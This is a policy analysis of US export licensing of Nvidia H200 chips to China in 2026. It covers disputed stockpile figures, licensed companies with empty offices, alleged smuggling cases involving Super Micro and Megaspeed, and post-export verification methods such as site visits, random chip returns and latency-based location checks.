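Several news outlets have reported that about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing won't approve large-scale imports. The figure comes from a single Reuters report in the first week of November. AsiaOne's article is a later Reuters story that refers back to that report, and Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, also credits Reuters, so neither independently confirms the figure.

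The figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with reported sales and licences. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the latest quarter and very little in the one before. The latest quarter's sales would cover the whole stock only if each chip sold for about $4,000. The stock would also be slightly larger than the total number of H200s that BigGo Finance counted as licensed, even without counting any that had reached the mainland.

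Nvidia may still own most of the chips and so not yet have counted them as sales. But if they had travelled by the licensed route, someone would already have paid roughly $4.5 billion in American import tariffs on goods that China might never admit. It seems odd that a company would keep shipping on those terms. Some of the chips may instead have reached Hong Kong outside the licensing scheme, or Reuters' sources may have counted orders as well as stock. A large stockpile probably exists, because Reuters' account of Beijing's restrictions matches everyone else's, but its size is very uncertain.

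The difference affects estimates of how much testing has taken place. If Nvidia exported only the chips it has reported as sold, American laboratories have certified shipments containing perhaps 100,000 chips. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are licensed exports, the laboratories have certified shipments containing several times as many in less than a year. BIS could find the total by adding up the certificates that exporters have filed.

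### Did the American detour add to Chinese suspicion?

Chinese authorities raised concerns about Nvidia's chips before the United States required any testing. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for advanced chips to carry tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any.

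A stop at an American laboratory might make this worse, because the chips spend days or weeks on American soil, where a government agency could tamper with them. Chinese officials have reason to worry about this, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and planting surveillance tools in it. A buyer cannot tell whether a laboratory ran only the tests it was supposed to run.

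However, no Chinese regulator or buyer appears to have publicly cited the testing as a reason to refuse the chips. Particle News reports that the plan to route chips through the United States and take 25 percent of the proceeds "has drawn suspicion in Beijing", but it doesn't name an official who expressed the suspicion, and the objection could be to the 25 percent share rather than the testing.

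Beijing's behaviour also suggests that it restricted imports more to reduce its dependence on American technology than out of concern about the laboratory. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which didn't pass through the United States. They later let ByteDance and Tencent import H200s, which should have passed through a laboratory if Nvidia followed the rule. A government that thought American laboratories were planting backdoors would be unlikely to let two of its most important technology companies install the chips, even in limited numbers. The detour may have given officials who already opposed imports another argument, but no public evidence shows that it changed a decision.

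### Licensed companies with empty offices

Reporters who visited the companies have provided the strongest evidence about the quality of the licensing. In an investigation published on 7 November, New York Times reporters looked for New Matrix, a 17-month-old Chinese company that the Commerce Department had approved to build H200s into AI servers (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, Turkish version). Its registered address, in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing, was an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory didn't list the company, and staff at the property office had no record of it.

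Chinese corporate records connected two of New Matrix's main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm, according to Times of AI. Commerce put Wise Road on its Entity List, the main American export blacklist, in 2024. Two analysts told Times of AI they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

New Matrix was the second such case. In September the Times had found an apparently unused office at the address of Maginfra, another approved company, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur. The newspaper also reported that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. It said BIS had cleared about two dozen firms in all to buy or handle H200s.

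An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front, because new companies sometimes register at one address and work at another. An owner's connection to a blacklisted firm doesn't establish who controls the business either. But New Matrix's job was to assemble servers, which takes a workshop, staff and a lot of electricity. BIS could have asked where the workshop was, but if it did, it hasn't published the answer.

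Some accounts are imprecise about what BIS approved these companies to do. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes them as buyers, while the Times reports that New Matrix had permission to assemble servers. An assembler may never own or use the chips, but it holds them after they leave the United States and before they reach the customer's data centre. A dishonest assembler could therefore divert them even if the customer named on the licence were genuine.

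Nobody has published evidence that either company received any chips. AiSeek notes that the reporting gives no quantity for New Matrix. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called both companies "fake" and said Nvidia had named them in its applications. He spoke of approval only conditionally, saying it would be a tremendous concern "if BIS approved the sale", whereas the Times reports the approval of New Matrix as fact.

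The replies so far have been general:

- BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026.
- Nvidia replied that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". It later told the Washington Examiner that its limited H200 shipments were legal and that BIS had authorised them.
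- New Matrix did not respond to the Times, and neither it nor Maginfra replied to CNBC.

BIS's figures show that it punishes some violations, but not how New Matrix passed its review. Nvidia answered with an opinion about what the Chinese military would want, which doesn't establish who owns New Matrix or where it works. Liza Tobin, a former China director on the National Security Council, told the Times she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was checking enough.

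### How carefully BIS reviewed the applications

The Information's report that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster suggests that the two cases were not just rare mistakes in a strict process, which would make them more important. However, the report relies on three unnamed people, and pressing staff to work faster is not the same as telling them to ignore problems. Nvidia's spokesman also defended the process by pointing out that it had lasted more than half a year, so at least some applications did not go through quickly. Still, applications can be delayed for months and then approved in a rush, particularly if one agency holds them up and another then clears them in a batch.

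The committee's records show that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr. The exporters apparently supplied this rating themselves. If Tencent and a company with no visible office received the same rating, it was useless for telling good buyers from bad ones.

All four companies in the table above are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, who had criticised the policy from the start, found it "astonishing" that such companies received more than 30 percent of the chips. That percentage is correct for the chips BIS approved, but nobody knows these companies' share of the chips delivered. The list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and doesn't ban exports, and the department added some of the companies only after BIS had granted their licences. The criticism is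 stronger for the companies that were already listed, because the exporter had to certify that the military would not get access to the chips, and BIS would have needed a good reason to believe this.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, read the same records more favourably. He told CNBC that BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips companies requested, so it was not approving everything. BIS pointed out that it had given Congress information on its denials and that several agencies take part in each decision.

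Rasgon is right that licensing cut the numbers substantially, by about 2.5 million chips if the requests were serious. But BIS may have cut them without judging any buyer to be unsafe. The January rule limits sales of each model to China to half of what American customers have received, and CNAS had estimated that this would allow nearly 900,000 H200s. BIS approved almost exactly that many chips. This could be a coincidence, particularly since the approved total includes AMD chips, but it would also make sense if BIS mostly trimmed orders to fit the limit. The limit may also have led companies to request far more chips than they needed. To show that it had screened the buyers, BIS would have to publish how many it turned down and why.

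### What the laboratory stop could have added

A laboratory test would have given the same result whether a chip was going to New Matrix or Alibaba. The limits on the trade came from BIS's licensing decisions and from the Chinese government.

The stop in the United States gave BIS a second chance to check the buyers, whether or not it planned one. BIS grants a licence before the test, and months can pass before the chips arrive. In that time, the Pentagon may add a buyer to its list, or a reporter may find that the buyer's office is empty. The Times published its findings about Maginfra in September, in the middle of the quarter in which Nvidia shipped most of its licensed chips. Any H200s then on their way to Maginfra would have had to go through an American laboratory, where BIS could have held them while it investigated. The January rule doesn't require BIS to recheck the buyer at that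 point, and there is no public sign that it did.

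## What inspection cannot show after export

An honestly conducted test shows that the chips were H200s on the day they left. To enforce the rest of the January 2026 rule, BIS would also have to know where the chips are now, who is using them, and for what purpose. For that information, it has only the exporter's statements.

### Where the chips are

The exporter tells BIS which company will ultimately receive the chips and describes the physical security at that company's site. Guards and locks keep intruders out but do little to stop an owner who wants to move the chips, because the guards work for the owner.

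A buyer can't lawfully transfer the chips to another company in China without a new licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still reviews applications for such transfers under a presumption of denial. But the regulations define a transfer as a change of end user or end use, so a company might not need permission to move H200s between two of its own Chinese data centres, unless its licence says otherwise.

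BIS would also have to learn that the chips had moved. Its licence and export records show how many chips a company has received, but not how many are in the building today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. BIS requires such logs, and twice-yearly reports, from data centres in a separate programme that lets approved operators receive chips without individual licences. It left that requirement out of the January rule.

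Each resale makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and distributors, who may sell to smaller resellers. Nvidia isn't liable for what a later reseller does unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. "Knew" is fairly broad here, since an exporter must look into warning signs and may not deliberately stay ignorant. The foreign reseller is liable too, and BIS can fine it from Washington. But putting a person on trial usually requires extradition, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

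### Who is using them

The exporter relies largely on information from the buyer to support its promise to keep out blacklisted and military users. The buyer supplies a description of its know-your-customer procedures and a list of intended remote users. The list must cover users who are, or whose ultimate parent company is, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

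A buyer's description of how it checks its customers is weak evidence that it carries out those checks. BIS could have asked for results, such as how many customers the buyer had turned away and why, or for a sample of the buyer's files, but the rule requires neither.

The list of remote users will soon be out of date, because a cloud company gains and loses customers all the time and the rule states no duty to update the list. It also omits some of the customers that matter most. A locally owned reseller in Singapore could rent time on the chips and pass it on to somebody in China, and the list would not have to name the reseller. The exporter's general promise about barred users would still apply, but BIS would have no name to look up. For a company the size of Alibaba, a complete list might include more Chinese businesses than BIS could look into.

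Checking the names properly is hard even for a willing company. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters today mostly collect documents showing a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and finances. A better check would trace the buyer's owners and compare them with the government's blacklists. Commercial software can do much of this, but it will miss an owner who isn't in its database. A KYC check also covers only one moment, like the laboratory test. Avellar and Grunewald recommend it for screening buyers before a sale and warn that it can't serve as continuous monitoring.

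### A barred user in a licensed data centre

Suppose a Chinese cloud company installs 10,000 tested H200s in the data centre named on its licence. A small software firm shows genuine registration papers and rents 500 of the chips for three months. The firm is working for a blacklisted military research institute, whose engineers log in from their own offices, upload their data, train a model and download the weights.

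At the end of the three months, the chips are in the right building and belong to the right company, and the laboratory's certificate is still accurate. Neither an inspector walking through the data centre nor anyone monitoring the chips' location would see anything wrong. But the exporter's statement that no barred party would get access is now false, though the exporter may have made it in good faith and the cloud company may not know that a barred party got access.

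The evidence is in the cloud company's records, which should show who paid, which chips the customer used and when. Tang and Tran observe that renting can be easier to trace than shipping because providers meter use to bill customers, and that providers can also cut a customer off at once. But only the provider has these records and this control over access. An American cloud company has to answer an American subpoena, but a Chinese one can ignore it, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

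New legislation wouldn't solve this for the licensed H200s. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export regulations did not directly cover cloud access as of July 2026, though BIS could restrict it through the terms of a chip licence. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would give BIS clearer authority, and that would help with chips in other countries. For H200s in China, BIS has already used its authority to make the exporter promise that barred users won't get access, but it has no way to find out whether they have.

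### Why military and civilian computing look alike

One team might train an image-recognition model to spot damaged parcels in a warehouse, while another trains one to find radar sites in satellite photographs. In both cases, the software turns each picture into a grid of numbers, and the chip repeatedly does the same arithmetic on those numbers until the model's guesses mostly match the correct labels.

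The chip also processes the label as a number. Category 7 might mean "crushed corner" or "radar dish", and the file that records which one isn't used in the chip's calculations. The two teams could use the same published program with the same settings, and the chip's speed, power consumption and memory traffic would then be nearly identical. No test of an H200, before or after export, can therefore classify it as civilian or military.

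Someone with access to the data centre's records could learn other things, such as how much computing a customer had done. The usual estimate is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A thousand H200s running for 30 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak would perform about 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a fairly capable language model. An insurance company or a navy might want such a model, so an inspector couldn't tell from the total alone whether the use was military. A small total isn't reassuring either, because some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing, as Avellar and Grunewald note.

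A customer can also divide its work. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened estimated that if a sensitive job could be split across about ten clusters, regulators would have to lower their threshold for scrutiny roughly tenfold. That would subject many more ordinary customers to scrutiny. Linking the pieces would mean comparing payments, identities and timing across accounts, which is a serious intrusion on researchers and businesses that have done nothing wrong.

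Another approach is to check whether the computing fits the customer's business. A small biology laboratory that suddenly rented thousands of chips would warrant further review. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as having low effectiveness, because a front company can claim a business that needs a lot of computing. The check would be even less useful for Tencent, whose real business is broad enough to explain almost any use of computing.

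Sometimes a model gains a military use only after it has been trained. A company may train a language model to handle customer complaints, and a military contractor may later adapt it to summarise intercepted messages. The military would then benefit from chips that were used for civilian work.

### The promises about model weights

The January rule tries to address this by restricting access to models trained on the chips as well as to the chips themselves. If the buyer or another user of the chips rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that this company will not transfer weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence, or without BIS's authorisation. The company also may not give barred users remote access, even indirectly, to "any algorithm" trained on the chips.

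Taken literally, these promises are very strict. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. A cloud company that trained such a model on licensed H200s could not name everyone who might download it, so it would need BIS's permission to publish. It would also have to keep military users out of any public chatbot based on the model. It's hard to believe that Chinese companies are following these terms exactly, or that BIS expects them to. BIS doesn't appear to have published guidance on what it expects.

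The promises are also loose because a company that keeps all its H200s for its own use, rather than renting them out, promises nothing about model weights. It is still subject to the ban on military use, but lawyers could dispute whether giving the military a finished model counts as military use of the chips.

Even a clear breach would be hard to prove, because a model's weights normally don't show which chips produced them. A company that owns H200s, buys Huawei's chips and rents others abroad could attribute a suspect model to any of them. The exporter may verify all this "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which in practice probably means asking the buyer.

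### Who could check inside China

BIS wrote that it "will routinely confirm" the relevant parts of what exporters certify. It can ask for invoices to check claims about the American market, such as how many H200s domestic customers have received. But it needs cooperation to check claims about China, because its officers can't enter a Chinese data centre and read the customer records unless the Chinese government and the company allow it.

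Nvidia and AMD can question their customers and refuse to sell if the answers are poor. They have the most influence before delivery, but that is also when they have the most to gain from accepting a weak answer. Independent auditors could do this work for a fee, but Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no system for accrediting them, and a Chinese company would still have to let them in.

Tang and Tran suggest that US intelligence agencies may now be better placed than anyone else to make enforcement credible. An agency that learned of a military project on a commercial cloud would have better evidence than any KYC description. But it might not want to reveal how it knew, which could make it hard for BIS to act openly. Intelligence agencies also have much to watch besides rented computing.

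*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Washington can't know how China is using computing power without something like a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme. That seems right but incomplete. Under the January rule, Chinese companies apply the scheme themselves and describe it to an American exporter, so Washington learns what they choose to tell it. Reporters did the most informative check made public so far when they went to the addresses of two licensed companies and found empty offices.

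### The Super Micro case

Smuggled chips don't go through the laboratory, and unlike licensed chips, they come without a buyer's name and address, or with false ones.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, sets out the prosecutors' allegations.

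According to prosecutors, the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say separately that at least $510 million worth of servers actually went to China from late April to mid-May 2025.

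The buyer then had to account for equipment it no longer had. The defendants allegedly filled its storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers. They showed these to Super Micro's compliance staff, including at an audit in August 2025. Security cameras later filmed them relabelling some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. The prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say whether it succeeded.

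In *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Freifeld (2026) reported in October that Sun had pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang is still at large, and no court has yet ruled on the charges against either of them.

A laboratory test before export would not have stopped the scheme that the prosecutors describe, because the deception was about the customer. The servers were genuine, many of them started out in the United States, and a laboratory would have found exactly the chips that the paperwork listed. The replicas didn't work, so they would have failed even the simplest laboratory test. The Commerce Department could have used such a test at the warehouse, long after the export.

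Prosecutors brought a second case the same month. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), a notice from a law-enforcement centre in Maryland, describes three people accused of trying to get millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. This case is also an allegation, and the scheme it describes is much smaller.

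### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. The company raises two separate concerns that are easy to confuse.

Inspection cannot show, for example, who rents the chips after export. It doesn't seem to be in dispute that Chinese companies rented chips they could not have bought, while the chips stayed outside China. US export regulations did not directly cover such leasing at the time, and BIS only moved against it in November 2026.

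Some of the hardware may also have gone to China itself. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after visits to its data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the decision to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying Nvidia had the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he promised that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with the government.

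Five days later, prosecutors made the accusation formally by expanding the Super Micro case and adding a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. They also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies develops components for missiles and radar, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao is a fugitive. AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) also attributes the claims to prosecutors. All three defendants are individuals. Megaspeed is not among them, and no court appears to have found that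 it diverted anything.

If the allegations are true, they also show how hard it is for a seller to judge a customer from visits. Nvidia had people inside Megaspeed's data centres and leverage from a business relationship worth billions of dollars, but its staff were left with only a sense of unease about some boxes. That unease led Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed, which already had the servers by then.

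Chips that stay in the United States can raise the same problem. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners. A sale within California isn't an export, so it involves no export licence or test, but the owners may be able to use the chips from China. CBS describes this as potential access and doesn't report that anyone has misused the chips.

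### How many chips smugglers have moved

Huang told the senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Grunewald notes that Huang had spent years saying there was no evidence of smuggling. Huang gave no number, and he wrote in his statement that no company could stop the trade alone. As recently as October, Nvidia had called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as quoted in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

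The best independent estimate is much larger than that phrase suggests. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. H100-equivalents measure computing power by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one and a Blackwell chip as more than one, so the number of physical chips could be lower than the estimate.

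Epoch AI began by adding up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Many of these documents contain allegations that no court has tested. Epoch AI then allowed for undetected smuggling, and its range is so wide because that amount is a matter of judgement. The bottom of the range is close to the documented total, so it assumes almost no undetected smuggling, which seems too optimistic.

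At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power. They would also far outnumber the roughly 80,000 chips that Nvidia shipped to China under licence in its latest quarter, judging by its reported sales. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the smuggling estimate covers several years. But most of the restricted Nvidia chips now in China have probably never been in an American testing laboratory.

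Two other methods give smaller figures because each covers only part of the trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 80,000 chips. Economists use the same method to look for tariff evasion, but it has a known weakness in that two customs services may classify the same goods differently or disagree about where they came from. The data are therefore consistent with smuggling but don't prove it. If the servers were smuggled, someone still declared them on arrival in China, so the smugglers were hiding them from Malaysia and the United States, not from Beijing.

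CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips in listings for servers and 400 in listings for separate cards. These figures imply that around 100,000 H100s were on offer as of December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Several sellers may have been advertising the same chips, and some may have had none. The total could also be too low, because a smuggler with a large regular customer has no need to advertise.

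*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the investigative non-profit C4ADS, traces the routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It documents shipments through Southeast Asia and universities in China acquiring restricted chips. The report doesn't give a total, but it usefully supports the other work because it starts with records of the recipients in China.

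Estimates of renting are even less certain. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, after excluding those that belong to China, to companies with no cloud business and to the leading American AI developers. If Chinese companies rented even 5 percent of those 9 million, they would have the use of 450,000, one and a half times Epoch AI's documented total for smuggling.

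### Whether licensed sales reduce smuggling

Supporters of the H200 sales reasonably respond that legal sales should take customers away from smugglers, and that a company with a licence has something to lose if it breaks the terms.

No one appears to have measured the first effect, but the Super Micro case offers slight evidence for it. The alleged rush of $510 million in servers came within weeks of the US government's April 2025 decision to stop sales of the H20, then the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Buyers who lost access to it may have turned to the smugglers. However, the smugglers also had another reason to hurry, because a US rule that would have capped chip exports to much of Southeast Asia was due to take effect in mid-May.

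October's report about China Telecom is weak evidence for the other side. The B300 is much faster than the H200, and the United States doesn't license it for China. If a state-owned company's network contained B300s ten months after Trump approved the H200, legal sales of the weaker chip had not satisfied every buyer. One report can't show whether smuggling overall had risen or fallen.

The year 2026 was a poor test because only tens of thousands of licensed H200s reached China, and they could hardly have replaced a trade on the scale that Epoch AI estimates. Tang and Tran expected more legal H200s to reduce the demand for renting, and tighter rules on renting to increase the demand for smuggled hardware. In November, BIS moved against leasing and Nvidia halted its shipments within days of each other, which narrowed both legal routes. If Tang and Tran are right, smuggling has become more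 attractive since then.

Even if legal sales replaced smuggled chips one for one, China would have as much computing power as before, so the change would not help slow its AI development. BIS would gain a named company to question about each chip, but how useful that is depends on whether the name belongs to a real business.

The second effect, that a lawful buyer has something to lose, is probably real for the largest companies. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, and few of them can have arrived. If Tencent let a barred institute use 500 of them and BIS found out, it could lose the rest, along with its other American suppliers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had worried that BIS would lose its leverage once buyers had their chips. Because so few chips have arrived, BIS still has most of that leverage, as long as buyers believe that shipments will start again.

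But China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. A large Chinese company that refused the military computing time because of a promise to an American exporter would be in a difficult position at home. The threat of losing future licences means much less to a 17-month-old company with no visible office, since its owners can register another company. Prosecutors say that servers went to China on behalf of Megaspeed, even though it was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia and had a great deal of future supply to lose.

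Customs records for 2026 may provide better evidence. If the gap between what Malaysia and China report shrank after August, when the licensed H200s began to arrive, and widened again after November, that would support the case for legal sales. If the gap stayed the same, the smugglers and the licensed sellers are probably serving different customers.

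## Checks after export and how an inspection could support them

Once AI chips are abroad, BIS or a private auditor can check on them in several ways. Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten methods that could be in place within about a year. They rated each one on how reliably it would catch a violation and how much access it needs. A method they rate "high" is hard to evade even for well-funded groups with state backing, while a "medium" one leaves a way round for a sophisticated evader. The ratings are their own judgement and don't come from trials. These are the seven that matter most here:

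| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Location | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video walkthroughs | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
| Response delay | Location | High | Not invasive |
| KYC audits | The buyer | Medium | Not invasive |
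| Audits of cloud capacity | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Only methods that check location received high ratings. Methods that check who uses a chip, or for what, were rated medium at best.

### Visiting the chips

Before a site visit, the owner sends the inspectors its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and delivery records. At the data centre, the inspectors pick a random sample of chips, compare their serial numbers with the list and photograph what they find. Without a list, they can't confirm that the right chips are there, but they can still catch a crude fraud, such as a company that has bought 50,000 chips and has room for only 5,000.

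The Super Micro indictment alleges that, in addition to the use of replica servers, one defendant tried to fool inspectors by posing as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to get their guides' names and credentials in advance and check them on arrival. They consider visits too expensive to be routine and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

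Cameras let an inspector check a site without travelling to it. The inspector can have them permanently installed, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does to watch nuclear material, with each camera in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. Alternatively, a staff member can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. Because software can now generate convincing fake video in real time, the auditor asks for unplanned actions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

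The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Checks at licensed data centres have a similar limit. They may reveal that some of a buyer's chips are missing, but they won't find those chips or a smuggler's undeclared data centre.

### Asking for chips back

Instead of sending inspectors to the chips, BIS could choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A missing chip, a late one or signs of tampering would lead to an investigation.

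A random check needs only a small sample if many chips are missing. If a company has secretly sold a tenth of its stock, a request for 30 random chips has a 96 percent chance of including at least one that it no longer has. If it has sold 1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent.

Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption for honest owners, because data centres already replace faulty chips. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 older Nvidia chips a year. BIS could also lend replacements while it examined the originals. Avellar and Grunewald may underestimate the disruption, however, because many H200s sit eight to a server and removing one could interrupt work on the other seven.

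The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. But two days is long enough to fly a chip in from somewhere else, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would show where the parcel was sent from. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. For that reason, the scheme might start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

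The scheme seems very unlikely to work in China. A Chinese company would have to hand expensive equipment to the American embassy on two days' notice, and the Chinese government could tell it not to.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

Verifying a chip's location by its response delay does not require a visit. An advanced AI chip contains a unique, secret cryptographic key. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server records how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is different each time.

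Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and half of the round trip is the journey back. The reply time therefore limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the calculated maximum.

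A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence of distance. A data centre in southern Malaysia should be able to answer a landmark in Singapore within a few milliseconds. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond reply rules out China. A 40-millisecond reply might come from China or from a badly connected building in Malaysia, and someone would have to investigate.

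The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. The highest annual figure is about the price of 420 H200s at $30,000 each.

The system can't locate a chip until someone has installed it and connected it to a network. If a thief diverted a shipment, the first sign would be missing location reports from the chips. Chips in storage can't be located either, so if hundreds of thousands of H200s are being stored in Hong Kong, landmarks couldn't find any of them.

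An owner can also interfere with the measurement. Sending the reply by a roundabout route makes a chip look further away, which hides its location but doesn't make it appear to be in another particular place. A fast private line can make a distant chip look closer, especially if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds. A system that assumes the full speed of light in fibre is much harder to fool but gives a looser limit on the chip's distance. Someone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could reply as that chip from another location.

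Avellar and Grunewald recommend putting many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion, and registering each chip at a particular site so that a slow reply stands out. Their high rating still seems slightly generous if a state backs the evader. It seems more reasonable for an ordinary smuggler, who would have to deceive the system about thousands of chips for as long as the customers used them.

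BIS already expects H200s licensed to China to be in the country. It needs to know whose building they are in, and the method is not precise enough to show that. Response times from two data centres 10 kilometres apart in Beijing would differ by a tenth of a millisecond, which normal variation in network traffic would hide. The method would also need landmarks in or near China and Chinese owners willing to let their chips respond to an American server. China's internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia, partly because members of Congress wanted tracking functions in its chips.

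### Auditing customer checks and cloud capacity

In a KYC audit, an independent auditor examines whether an exporter checked its customers properly. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the exporter upload a report on each large customer to a BIS website. Each report would list the customer's owners, sites, intended use and any warning signs. Software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records and flag any large customer without a report. BIS staff would read the high-risk reports.

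That comparison guards against the scheme's main weakness, that an exporter might fail to report a customer. It is less useful against a report that is complete but wrong. An auditor working from corporate records might have noticed New Matrix's link to a blacklisted investor, since reporters found it in Chinese records. But a more careful front company would use owners with no visible connection to such an investor.

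An audit of cloud capacity measures how much computing a provider has supplied to each customer. The provider adds up each customer's usage from its allocation logs, checks the total against the hours it billed, and reports twice a year. In the earlier example of a military institute renting 500 chips through a small software firm, the audit would show that the firm had a surprisingly large bill for its size. That would give BIS a reason to ask about the firm's usage, though the audit wouldn't identify the institute.

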